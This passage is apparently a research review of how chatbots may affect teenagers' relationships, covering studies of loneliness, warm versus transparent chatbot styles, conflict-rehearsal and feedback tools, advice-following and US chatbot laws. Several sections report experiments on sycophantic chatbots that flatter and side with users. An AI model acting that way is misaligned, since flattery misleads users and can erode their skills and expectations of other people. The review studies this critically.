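These results are evidence against the idea that a few weeks of chatting with a chatbot makes an average person lonely. They are less useful for testing whether chatbots replace time with people, because the word games and journals used for comparison take up time too. If half an hour with a companion chatbot replaces half an hour with friends, half an hour of word games might do the same, and the two groups would look alike. Comparing chatbot users with people who carried on as normal would be a better test.

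People who volunteer for a study and chat as instructed also differ from people who can't stop using chatbots. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* cites an analysis of more than 3 million AI conversations in which some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and less social contact, while shorter conversations were associated with better well-being. An experiment with 183 ordinary participants might include only a few such heavy users. Researchers can't ethically make someone spend five hours a day with a chatbot, but they could ask some heavy users, chosen at random, to cut down and see whether they spend more time with friends.

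*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots and well-being, similarly concludes that researchers have documented displacement in some groups of users but haven't yet measured its effect on the population as a whole.

### Lonely, or out of practice?

Almost all of this research measures loneliness, distress or well-being. The Arizona State researchers worry about those too, but their argument depends on relationship skills, and lonely teenagers aren't always the ones who lack them. A popular girl who checks every awkward message with a chatbot may never feel lonely, yet get little practice at judging her own words. A boy who has just moved to a new town may be very lonely but good at making up after a quarrel.

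Eva Telzer, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who worked with Maheux on the keystroke study, told CBS News that some teenagers no longer trust themselves to make decisions and need feedback from AI before they feel an idea is all right. This worry is closer to the popular girl's case, and a survey about loneliness wouldn't detect that kind of reliance on AI.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times over a short period. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted later anxiety about dealing with people, and students with more of that anxiety tended to become lonelier.

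A chatbot may therefore have eased some students' loneliness for a time while making people seem more daunting. The Arizona State researchers would expect roughly this result if students were avoiding difficult conversations, but anxious students may also have been the ones who found chatbots most supportive. Among students who had more support from people in their lives at the start, the harmful pattern was weaker and the helpful one was stronger.

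Anxiety is only a rough guide to skill, since plenty of nervous people handle a disagreement well once it starts. To measure skill, researchers would have to watch teenagers deal with other people. They could film pairs of friends settling a disagreement, as Allen's team did with its 13-year-olds, and film them again a year later. If teenagers who had taken most of their quarrels to a chatbot improved less than classmates who started out equally skilled but hadn't done so, the case that chatbot use deprives teenagers of practice would be much stronger. Ha's team could do a simpler version by asking about chatbots in its 18-month study of teenage couples.

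## Do chatbots change what teenagers expect of other people?

The Arizona State researchers use the term "maladaptive relational learning" for teenagers coming to expect people to agree as quickly as a chatbot does. Related experiments with adults suggest that a flattering chatbot can make talking to other people seem to take slightly more effort, but researchers don't yet seem to have tested this in teenagers.

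A chatbot can harm a teenager in this way only if several steps all occur, and there is little evidence for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Chatbots are always available and tend to agree | Strong, although few tests involve teenage users |
| Teenagers see them as somewhat like people | An experiment in which 11- to 15-year-olds read conversations but didn't have any |
| Teenagers expect the same of friends and partners | Small effects in adults, and interviews with young adults |
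| Their relationships suffer | Slightly lower satisfaction among adults over three weeks |
| They become more vulnerable to rejection or dating violence | A correlation from research on relationships between people |

Chatbots tend to flatter their users. Stanford Medicine (2025) calls the result a "frictionless" relationship. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 adults tried three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. About 55% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

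### Two chatbots answer the same student

Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, for *I am here for you*. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

Each parent and child read two short conversations in random order. In both, a student whose project group has ignored their ideas talks to a chatbot and decides to speak to the group the next day. One chatbot used a relational style, with warm first-person language and promises such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". The other used a transparent style, which was also kind but pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings and referred to students in general.

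Among the children, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Fewer parents preferred the relational chatbot (53%), while 29% preferred the transparent one and 18% liked both equally. The children's percentages leave out 27 who didn't want to chat with either and four who weren't sure. With them included, about 60% preferred the relational chatbot.

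The children also rated both chatbots on five-point scales.

| Average rating by children | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The researchers conclude that children found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. But that difference is larger than the difference in trust, which they treat as real. The trust result also isn't among those they list as holding up in further checks. The evidence for differences in closeness, likeability and humanness is stronger.

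Children who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, as rated by their parents, than those who preferred the transparent style, by about half a standard deviation. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their friendships, also rated by parents, were worse than those of children who liked both styles, but not clearly worse than those of children who preferred the transparent one. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent style, so comparisons with that group are uncertain.

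If the pattern is real, it is concerning because a child with few close friends has fewer chances to discover that people don't behave like chatbots. But a one-time study can't show whether poor relationships lead children to prefer warm chatbots.

The children read transcripts of someone else's conversation and didn't talk to either chatbot, so their ratings are first impressions. The humanness scale included how realistic the chatbot seemed and how clearly it communicated, so a high score doesn't mean a child took it for a person. The researchers also didn't ask what the children expected of their friends.

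The transparent chatbot also suggested that the group might have overlooked the student's ideas unintentionally, while the relational one said "I hate that happened to you" and gave no innocent explanation. Some children may therefore have liked the relational chatbot as much for taking their side as for its warmth.

### My AI and other everyday chatbots

Teenagers who use a chatbot themselves may react less strongly. For *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (2025), Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs surveyed 303 pupils at five Belgian secondary schools about My AI, a chatbot built into Snapchat. The pupils who had messaged it, about 70%, rated how often they felt various emotions afterwards, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Positive emotions such as happiness and inspiration averaged 2.04, and negative ones such as distress averaged 1.58.

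A chatbot that seldom leaves teenagers happy or inspired seems unlikely to become their standard for friendship. However, a few teenagers may have grown very fond of it without changing the average much. The survey took place in August and September 2023, only months after Snapchat made My AI free to all users, and newer chatbots may be more appealing.

Younger pupils were more likely to have used My AI and felt more positive after using it. Vanhoffelen and colleagues had suggested that older teenagers might be better at telling a chatbot from a person. Kim's team found no link between age and how human the chatbots seemed, but their oldest participants were 15.

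People can also come to see a chatbot as a companion without looking for one. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 47% of users whose main purpose wasn't companionship described their chatbot in terms of companionship.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University hope to find early signs of unhealthy attachment to general-purpose chatbots and the right moment to intervene, according to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026). They are reading court documents from cases in which people allege that a chatbot caused harm, and developing simulated conversations in which an AI system plays the user.

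The university's November 2026 announcement gives no results yet. Court documents may show how severe cases developed, but those cases are unusual. Simulations could show whether a chatbot becomes more flattering over many conversations, but not whether a real teenager would then lose patience with a friend.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A chatbot's manner can change how adults see it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one language model, with manners ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions and showed a personal interest in the user.

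The researchers made the different versions of the chatbot with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity or subtracted from it. Adding more of it made the model friendlier, so they could adjust its warmth in small steps. They then assigned people to versions at random.

On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people who used the friendlier versions rated the chatbot 14 points closer to a friend than people who used the colder versions did. They were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, again on 100-point scales. On average, though, people saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. Moderate friendliness had the strongest effects, and the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less friendly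 than the version with the strongest effects.

In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on. If chatbots become less interesting with use, they may not compete much with friends. More worryingly, 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time yet felt sadder about parting from it, which the researchers see as a possible sign of dependence.

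The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The trial supports the idea that people can come to see a chatbot as a friend, but its main results don't cover whether this changes what they expect of other people.

### Do other people start to seem like hard work?

In a more direct test, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 American adults to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally discuss it with. Participants then talked it over with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot, assigned at random. Those who had the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make their friend, relative or partner understand.

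The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, meaning a random person from the flattering group would expect more effort than one from the neutral group about 55 times in 100. A single conversation slightly changed what people expected of someone they knew. But the new expectation may have been accurate, because explaining a problem to a friend, who may ask awkward questions, often takes more effort than explaining it to a chatbot that agrees.

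A longer experiment examined how 1,364 adults felt about their social lives. Over three weeks, some had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally well understood by them. But users of the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by other people. The researchers think comparing people with the chatbot explains much of the lower satisfaction, because people seem less special when a program appears to understand just as well.

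The Arizona State researchers fear something close to this, but the effect is small, and they had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also compared the flattering chatbot with a neutral one rather than with no chatbot. They took an extra step to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so ordinary chatbots probably fall between the two.

A separate experiment with 1,099 people did not support another possible explanation, that complaining about a friend to a flattering chatbot makes people think worse of the friend. One conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

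*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people stop using AI. They reported more support and more in-person contact than a control group. Their satisfaction with social interactions was also higher, as the carry-over idea predicts, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Higher standards and unrealistic ones

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the most vivid accounts of changed expectations, drawn from interviews with 16 people about romances they had with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. A 22-year-old man said he had come to want a partner who was "a little more obedient". He had created his AI girlfriend, and she accepted him unconditionally. He knew it was unrealistic to want this from a person, but couldn't help it. A 19-year-old man treated the chatbot Grok as "the perfect model"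 and said he quickly saw people's faults when he compared them with it.

A 21-year-old woman's AI companion played a multimillionaire with a sports car and a mansion, which for a while made her think such men were easy to find. A romance novel could presumably leave the same impression. Wanting a partner to obey is more worrying, because a future girlfriend would have to live with that expectation.

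Other participants had raised their standards in ways that sound healthy. One woman's former boyfriend never listened to her. After talking to a chatbot that did, she wanted a partner who would listen. A man's former girlfriend had disliked him talking to anyone else, but his AI companion encouraged him, and he came to see this as a better way to treat a partner. Expectations like these might make someone quicker to leave a controlling relationship.

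Teenagers can reasonably expect a partner to listen to them, but not to obey them. A survey that measured only whether teenagers expect more of partners would not distinguish between these expectations.

The companions weren't always agreeable. One man told his companion that a classmate had bullied him, and it replied that it wasn't interested in talking about that. Others argued with their companions after a company tightened its safety rules. So even people in love with a chatbot may learn that it can disappoint them.

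One woman said that after so much validation from her AI companion, she found it harder to comfort other people. This is a loss of skill more than a new expectation, and it might affect her friends even if she asked no more of them than before.

These are participants' own impressions, and Chen and Hiniker warn against treating them as proof of what AI romance causes. The participants had sought out or drifted into AI romance, which most teenagers haven't tried. A 14-year-old who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel may be affected much less.

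### From disappointment to dating violence

The evidence is weakest for the most serious harm. Chen and Hiniker cite earlier research in which young adults with unrealistic expectations tended to have less committed and less satisfying relationships and, in some cases, experience of domestic violence. This is a correlation, and a bad relationship could also change what someone expects. The research also doesn't show that expectations learned from a chatbot would have the same effect.

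Different expectations would also create different risks. A boy who expects obedience might become controlling, while a girl who expects instant reassurance might take a slow reply as rejection, which would hurt but wouldn't put her in danger. ASU News lists rejection and dating violence together, but researchers would need to measure them separately.

Small effects also shrink along a chain like this, because they multiply. Suppose chatbot use changes expectations by 0.2 standard deviations, each standard deviation of change in expectations worsens relationships by 0.2, and each standard deviation of worse relationships raises vulnerability by 0.2. The overall effect is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008 standard deviations, which is far too small to notice. These numbers are illustrative, and years of heavy use could have a larger effect than three weeks. A tiny average effect could also hide serious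 harm to a few teenagers.

The chatbot in Ha's example, which backs up a controlling boyfriend, could do harm without changing what he expects of other people. He may have wanted control before he used a chatbot, and bad advice on a single evening could encourage him to act on that wish.

### Separate expectations for separate relationships

People usually expect different things of different relationships. A teenager can enjoy a dog that is always pleased to see her without resenting a brother who isn't. Someone who sees a therapist doesn't normally expect friends to listen for an hour and ask for nothing in return. In the same way, teenagers might learn to expect an answer every time from a chatbot but not from a person.

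Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence that people start with different expectations of AI systems and of people close to them. They asked 228 adults how important various kinds of support would be from each. Participants rated understanding and reassurance as much more important from someone close, but practical information as about equally important from either. This difference may shrink with experience, though. In another of the experiments, 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot, and the flattering version gave them more of the understanding and reassurance that people mainly want from each other.

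Fu and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, suggest why chatbots might be harder than pets to keep separate from people. They place people, animals and nature on a scale by how fully each can respond. AI's position is odd because its replies can be nearly as responsive as a person's but have no feelings behind them. The theory is untested, as Fu and Zhao acknowledge, but it shows where the comparison with a dog fails. Unlike a dog, My AI sends a teenager messages, and they appear in the same app as messages from friends.

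People's bonds with chatbots may be weaker than is often assumed. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers found that people can form meaningful connections with them, but did not find that these connections amount to true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. This is more reassuring about dependence than about expectations of other people, since someone can get used to instant replies without being attached to the chatbot.

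Carrying expectations over from chatbots to people could even do some good. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports the 21-day trial that compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. People who saw Replika as more human-like tended to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. By the last day, the correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

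That link is very strong, but it may partly reflect how much people liked Replika, since those who liked it could have rated everything about it more highly. How human Replika seemed to them was not significantly linked to their scores on a broader questionnaire about their social lives. The trial therefore doesn't show whether Replika changed their relationships or only what they said about Replika.

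### How to test it in teenagers

Researchers could ask teenagers, before and after several months of chatbot use, how soon a particular friend should reply to a message, how often the friend should take their side, and how bad it would be if the friend told them they were wrong. The researchers would also ask the same questions about chatbots. If teenagers carry their expectations of chatbots over to friends, both sets of answers should change; otherwise, only the answers about chatbots should.

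Researchers could test whether the chatbot caused the change by recruiting teenagers who already use one and randomly giving half of them a version that disagrees more readily. Nobody would have to use a chatbot more than before. Researchers could test Kim's two styles in much the same way, by having children talk to the chatbots for a month instead of reading about them.

The friends should answer questions as well, because a teenager who has become more demanding may not notice. The study would also need roughly 400 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction.

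## When does a chatbot help a teenager with relationships?

A chatbot seems most likely to help when it gives a teenager honest feedback on something they then do with another person. The best evidence for this comes from purpose-built training programs, not from ChatGPT or Character.AI, and researchers tested most of those programs on adults. Much of the evidence that ordinary chatbots help comes from users' own accounts.

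### Teenagers with nobody suitable to ask

The Arizona State researchers expect chatbots to be most useful to teenagers who struggle to get support elsewhere, and many teenagers go without professional help. According to Hopelab, an American non-profit that works on young people's mental health, 18% of those aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% of them, or about 7% of the age group, received no mental health care.

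These figures show that teenagers need help, but not that chatbots provide it. They are also about depression, and a teenager without a therapist may still have a relative who gives good advice about friendships.

The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health found that young people give a lack of support as a reason for using AI. Hopelab cites a 2026 report from the Rithm Project in which nearly half of the teenagers who used AI for emotional support said they turned to it more often than to people in their lives. Some of them may have had few people to turn to, and others may have stopped trying to get support from people.

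It is harder to establish whether the chatbot then helps. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of the American and Brazilian teenagers surveyed, all of whom already used chatbots, found AI advice helpful for making informed decisions. The advice covered subjects such as health and planning for college. More than half had also asked parents or peers about the same topics. That eases the worry that chatbots are replacing these conversations, but it also means many of these teenagers had someone else to ask, so their approval is weak evidence that chatbots help those who don't.

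A gay 15-year-old in a small town who hasn't come out to anyone can ask a chatbot how other people told their families, and nobody at school will hear that he asked. That could help him a great deal, even if the benefit never shows up in a survey of well-being. But the chatbot can't predict how his father will react, and the boy will probably need to talk to a person at some point, perhaps a cousin or someone on a helpline. A good study of chatbot access would follow teenagers like him, with and without a chatbot, and compare whether and how soon they talked to such a person.

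Disabled people's experience is mixed too. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* describes autistic people who ask ChatGPT about problems at work. The researchers found that ChatGPT sometimes gave questionable advice, and autistic people disagree about whether using it this way is a good idea.

### Skills that teenagers say they have used

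In the 2025 survey behind *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, about 39% of the 758 teenagers who used AI companions said they had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life. That is about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed. The skills they could choose from were starting conversations, giving advice, expressing emotions, apologising or resolving conflicts, standing up for oneself and romantic interactions.

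The total includes anyone who chose at least one of these, so a boy who borrowed an opening line for a party counts the same as a girl who rehearsed an apology to her sister and then made it. Nobody asked the sister how the apology went, and the girl can't know whether she would have apologised just as well without rehearsing.

Still, the answer is evidence against the simplest version of the Arizona State argument, that talking to AI only reduces teenagers' practice with people. Some teenagers believe they used something from their chatbot conversations with a real person. Controlled studies can show whether practice with a chatbot works, because they compare people who had it with similar people who didn't.

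### Rehearsing a quarrel

The most relevant of these studies, *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023), describes a program in which people practise a conflict with a simulated opponent. It uses a theory that sorts much of what people say in disputes into three approaches, called power, rights and interests. The girl whose best friend went to the cinema without her could use power by making a threat ("I'll tell everyone how you treat people"), rights by appealing to a rule ("best friends invite each other"), or interests by talking about what each of them wants ("I felt left out, and I miss doing things with you"). Threats and appeals to rules tend to draw more of the same from the other person, so the program steers users towards interests.

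At each turn, the program selects the approach the opponent would take next. It then estimates how close the conflict is to being resolved and writes a reply to match. The user also sees other messages they could have sent and how the opponent might have answered.

The researchers recruited 40 American adults. All of them could watch a four-minute video on the theory and read a summary, and 20 of them could also practise with the program. Training lasted at most 25 minutes. Everyone was then given a new scenario and had a dispute by text chat with a researcher who didn't know which training they had received.

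Those who had practised talked about interests an average of 3.0 times and made 2.9 concrete proposals, compared with 1.5 of each in the other group. They used threats or coercion 1.0 times, compared with 2.9. The two groups did about equally well on a quiz about the theory. Practice had changed what people did in an argument without improving their ability to name the strategies, which supports Ha's view that people learn these skills by using them.

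The study is small, and its test suited the training. The researcher playing the opponent retaliated against threats and gave way to repeated cooperation, as the theory predicts. A real friend might stay angry whatever a teenager says. The test also came straight after the training and used text, so it can't show whether anyone argued better with a flatmate a month later. People with only a short video and a summary to study probably spent less time preparing.

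### Practice without feedback

Two other experiments suggest that practising with a simulated person isn't enough. In *IMBUE* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), 86 people rehearsed difficult conversations from their own lives, using a therapy method that teaches people to describe the facts, say how they feel and ask clearly for what they want. Some had only the simulated conversation, while others also got suggestions and ratings on each message.

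The simulation alone raised people's confidence by 27% and reduced their fear by 16%, but it didn't significantly improve their skill. With feedback, skill improved by 17.6%. The improvement in skill carried over to a new and harder situation, but the changes in confidence and fear did not.

A teenager who rehearses with a chatbot that merely plays along might therefore go into the real conversation more confident but no more skilled. That confidence is still useful if she would otherwise have said nothing. It may also explain why teenagers tell researchers that AI prepared them well, since people can easily mistake confidence for skill.

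Practice without feedback can even make some skills worse. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to talk to simulated patients with or without AI feedback. Those with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, while those without it became less empathetic, by about half a standard deviation.

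The researchers think the simulated patients caused this. The patients objected when counsellors rushed to offer solutions, so counsellors offered fewer. But the patients reacted much the same way to kind and cold replies, so counsellors without feedback had little reason to keep being kind. A teenager could learn something similar from a companion chatbot that is just as warm after an insult as after an apology.

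### A trial that included teenagers

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested a program called Noora on 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35, with an average age of 18 or 19. All of them had trouble responding when someone shared good or bad news. Half used Noora for about four weeks while the rest waited to use it.

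Noora gives the user a statement such as "My current job is too stressful". The user says whether it is positive, neutral or negative, then replies. If the reply is "Well mine isn't", Noora explains that this sounds uncaring and offers a better answer. The researchers asked users to do this ten times a day, five days a week.

Before and after the trial, each participant had a 20-minute video call with a specialist who worked several such statements into the conversation. The share of suitable replies rose from 17% to 51% among people who had used Noora and from 29% to 31% among those on the waiting list. In Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025), Koegel says that checking for improvement outside the program was the main goal, because much research on AI training never does so.

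These results call for caution, partly because the Noora group started out lower and so had more room to improve. A technical fault also led the researchers to remove the first ten people assigned to Noora and recruit ten others later, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives. The skill is also narrow. "Oh no!" counted as a suitable reply to news of a terrible day, and someone could learn to say it without getting any better at settling a quarrel.

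A second study used Noora in a workplace. *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes how three autistic interns aged 19 to 22 started using it at different times, so that the researchers could see whether each one improved only after starting. All three did, and one intern's share of suitable replies rose from about half to between 75% and 100%.

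Developers of programs for younger children have often limited what the software can say. In *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026), researchers gave robots for primary school pupils a fixed script to keep the children safe. *Lilo* (2026) describes an earlier program, FearNot!, in which children watched animated bullying and advised the victim as an "invisible friend". Research on it suggested that such scenes can encourage empathy and make children more willing to step in, even without a chatbot that can talk about anything.

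### Why an ordinary chatbot is different

These programs differ from a general chatbot mainly in that they more readily tell users when they have done something badly. When Shaikh's team simply asked GPT-4 to play an angry opponent, it started offering solutions before the user had tried to resolve anything. When the team added a score for the conflict but no theory behind it, the opponent stayed angry whatever the user did. Only the complete version gave way when the user had earned it. Newer models may play the role better, but a chatbot that tends to side with its user is still poorly suited to playing an opponent.

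The feedback also follows a standard that experts helped set beforehand. Specialists wrote or checked Noora's model answers, and experienced counsellors helped design the feedback for the novices. But two people who reviewed a sample of Noora's verdicts agreed with only 85% of them. In one case Noora marked down "Sorry to hear that. Me too" for shifting attention to the speaker, though many friends would find it comforting.

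A teenager could get some of this help from ChatGPT by asking it to play her friend, stay annoyed and then list what she did badly. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team found models become more critical when told to begin their answer with "wait a minute". But the teenager has to want criticism and think to ask for it, and someone who is sure her friend is selfish may do neither.

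Noora also gives users little reason to keep talking to it. Its developers prevented open-ended conversation because they feared that autistic users might treat it as a friend and become more isolated. Companion apps that offer "practice" have no such limit, so a user can easily go from practicing for a relationship to having one with the chatbot.

### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

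Most teenagers who ask a chatbot about a friend want advice rather than practice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on what happens after people get advice from a chatbot. It was run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the experiment, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen group talked about hobbies.

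Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Over 60% followed advice that an automated grader had classed as high-stakes, so they didn't seem much more careful when more was at stake. Younger adults were more likely to follow advice than older ones, which makes the quality of advice to teenagers more important if the pattern continues below 18.

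Their well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation, and by the follow-up there was no clear difference. People who followed the advice did report greater improvements, but so did people who followed tips about their hobbies. These improvements may have more to do with the sort of person who acts on advice than with the advice itself.

Comparing conversations about relationships with conversations about hobbies is a demanding test, since chatting about guitars is more pleasant than describing a failing friendship. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation might have helped, or neither. Well-being after a few weeks is also a poor measure of relationship advice, because a girl who takes the advice to apologise to her brother may feel miserable doing it and still be right to apologise. The researchers could have learned more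 by asking the other people in these relationships.

The conversations were probably safer than everyday ones, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, 0.09% of the total, before anyone saw them. A reply can pass that filter and still be bad advice about a quarrel, for example by encouraging someone to wait for an apology when they should be the one apologizing.

### What adult users think of the advice

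Elon University's poll *The Rise of AI Companions* (not the 2025 paper of the same name) surveyed American adults who had used AI in the past six months for personal purposes such as advice, company or amusement, a group that makes up 27% of adult internet users. Of those surveyed, 53% said they turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 51% found it at least moderately helpful for handling social situations.

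Fewer of them found AI helpful with romantic or sexual problems (38% in one part of the report and 39% in another) than with learning (82%). Both of the lower figures exceed the 29% who said they had used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships, so some people may have been rating help they had never asked for.

The poll leaves out people who tried asking a chatbot for personal advice but gave up more than six months earlier, so it probably overstates how good the advice is. It also shows that people can be satisfied with the advice and still have doubts about it. While 71% said AI gave them good advice, 35% said it sometimes agreed with them too much. Only 6% said it sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people.

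A chatbot could have that effect without discouraging anyone, though. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 adults to get relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version that remembered nothing between sessions, some used one that remembered earlier conversations, and some used one that had their answers to a long questionnaire. All three groups found the chatbot more useful as the week went on.

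By the end, people with the first two versions had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had been given their questionnaire answers stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers speculate that this version felt more like a machine and so was harder to treat as a substitute for a person. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how people's answers would have changed without one.

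If the fall is real, a chatbot that gives good advice may still have a drawback. People may ask their friends less because the chatbot is easier to ask, even if it never flatters them or says anything false.

### When help is most likely

The experiments support using a chatbot for a specific task that leads to a real conversation. A boy who wants to tell his best friend to stop mocking his accent could practise for ten minutes, learn that his first attempt sounded like a threat, and try again before speaking to his friend the next day. The practice helps him less if the chatbot praises his first attempt, and even less if it makes him feel so much better that he never has the conversation.

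If a teenager has nobody else to ask, even mediocre advice may be better than none, particularly if it suggests finding a person they can trust. These trials didn't test that directly, because they didn't specifically recruit people who had nobody to ask.

Nearly all the evidence from controlled studies is about adults, including the studies of practice quarrels and novice counsellors and the two experiments on advice. The Elon poll was also of adults. Noora's trial included people as young as 11, but it combined them with adults, and all the participants were autistic. The surveys of teenagers by Common Sense Media and by Bickham and colleagues record only what teenagers think they gained.

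Teenagers could gain more than adults from practising with a chatbot, since they have more to learn. They may also be worse at telling when the practice is unrealistic. An adult who rehearses an argument with a chatbot can compare it with hundreds of real ones and notice that the chatbot gave in too easily. A 13-year-old who has never had a serious falling-out may assume that people give in that easily too.

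## Do current rules and designs address the concern?

Current rules and designs mostly don't address the concern. American chatbot laws deal mainly with suicide, sexual content and chatbots that pass for people or licensed professionals. China's rules come closer to addressing the Arizona State researchers' worry, because they forbid companies from making it a goal to replace users' social lives. But there is little evidence so far that any law or company policy makes teenagers better at dealing with people.

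### Keeping teenagers off companions

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. The GUARD Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would bar minors from all AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates object that its language is too broad, according to The Record (*Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

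A ban works only if companies know who is a minor. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, describes three ways to find out. A company can ask for a date of birth, estimate age from how someone behaves on the service, or demand a document such as a driving licence. A 13-year-old can get past the first check by typing a different birth year. Estimates will sometimes classify a mature 15-year-old as an adult. Documents are harder to fake, but adults have to hand them over too, and a boy can still use his older brother's account.

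The teenagers who met the Arizona State researchers considered age verification ineffective. In April 2026, a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu complained that many apps' modes for minors were a formality, with no compulsory identity check, and that teenagers bypassed them easily. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists age verification among the ineffective social media policies that legislators are now copying for chatbots.

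Even a perfect age check on companion apps would miss most of the conversations that raise this concern. A girl whose best friend went to the cinema without her can ask ChatGPT about it even if she can't use Character.AI. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a survey in which 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, far more than used any other chatbot. She also cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. JCOTS concludes that lawmakers gain nothing by separating AI companions from other chatbots that people use for company.

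### What American laws require

In the first seven months of 2026, state legislators introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 became law. Ten of those laws had specific provisions for minors, partly because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

Several states copied California's SB 243, which passed in 2025. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The table, based on information from JCOTS and Hawley's office, compares SB 243 with three bills in Congress.

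| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Main duties concerning minors |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Law | Have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; keep sexually explicit material from known minors; tell them the chatbot isn't human; remind them every three hours to take a break |
| KIDS Act | Passed the House | Tell them the chatbot isn't human; offer crisis resources; suggest a break after three hours |
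| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced | The same, plus policies on sexual material, drugs, alcohol and gambling |
| GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee | Keep minors off AI companions; check the age of companion users; prevent sexual content and encouragement of self-harm or violence |

Most of these duties concern acute dangers. The two that might affect relationships are the break reminder and the notice that the chatbot isn't human, and neither seems likely to do much.

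In the keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues, young people sent about six messages on a typical day when they used an AI app. Someone who sends six messages won't use the app long enough to see a three-hour reminder, even if all six are about a quarrel they never raise with their friend. The reminder could help the few who talk to a chatbot all evening, if they don't dismiss it.

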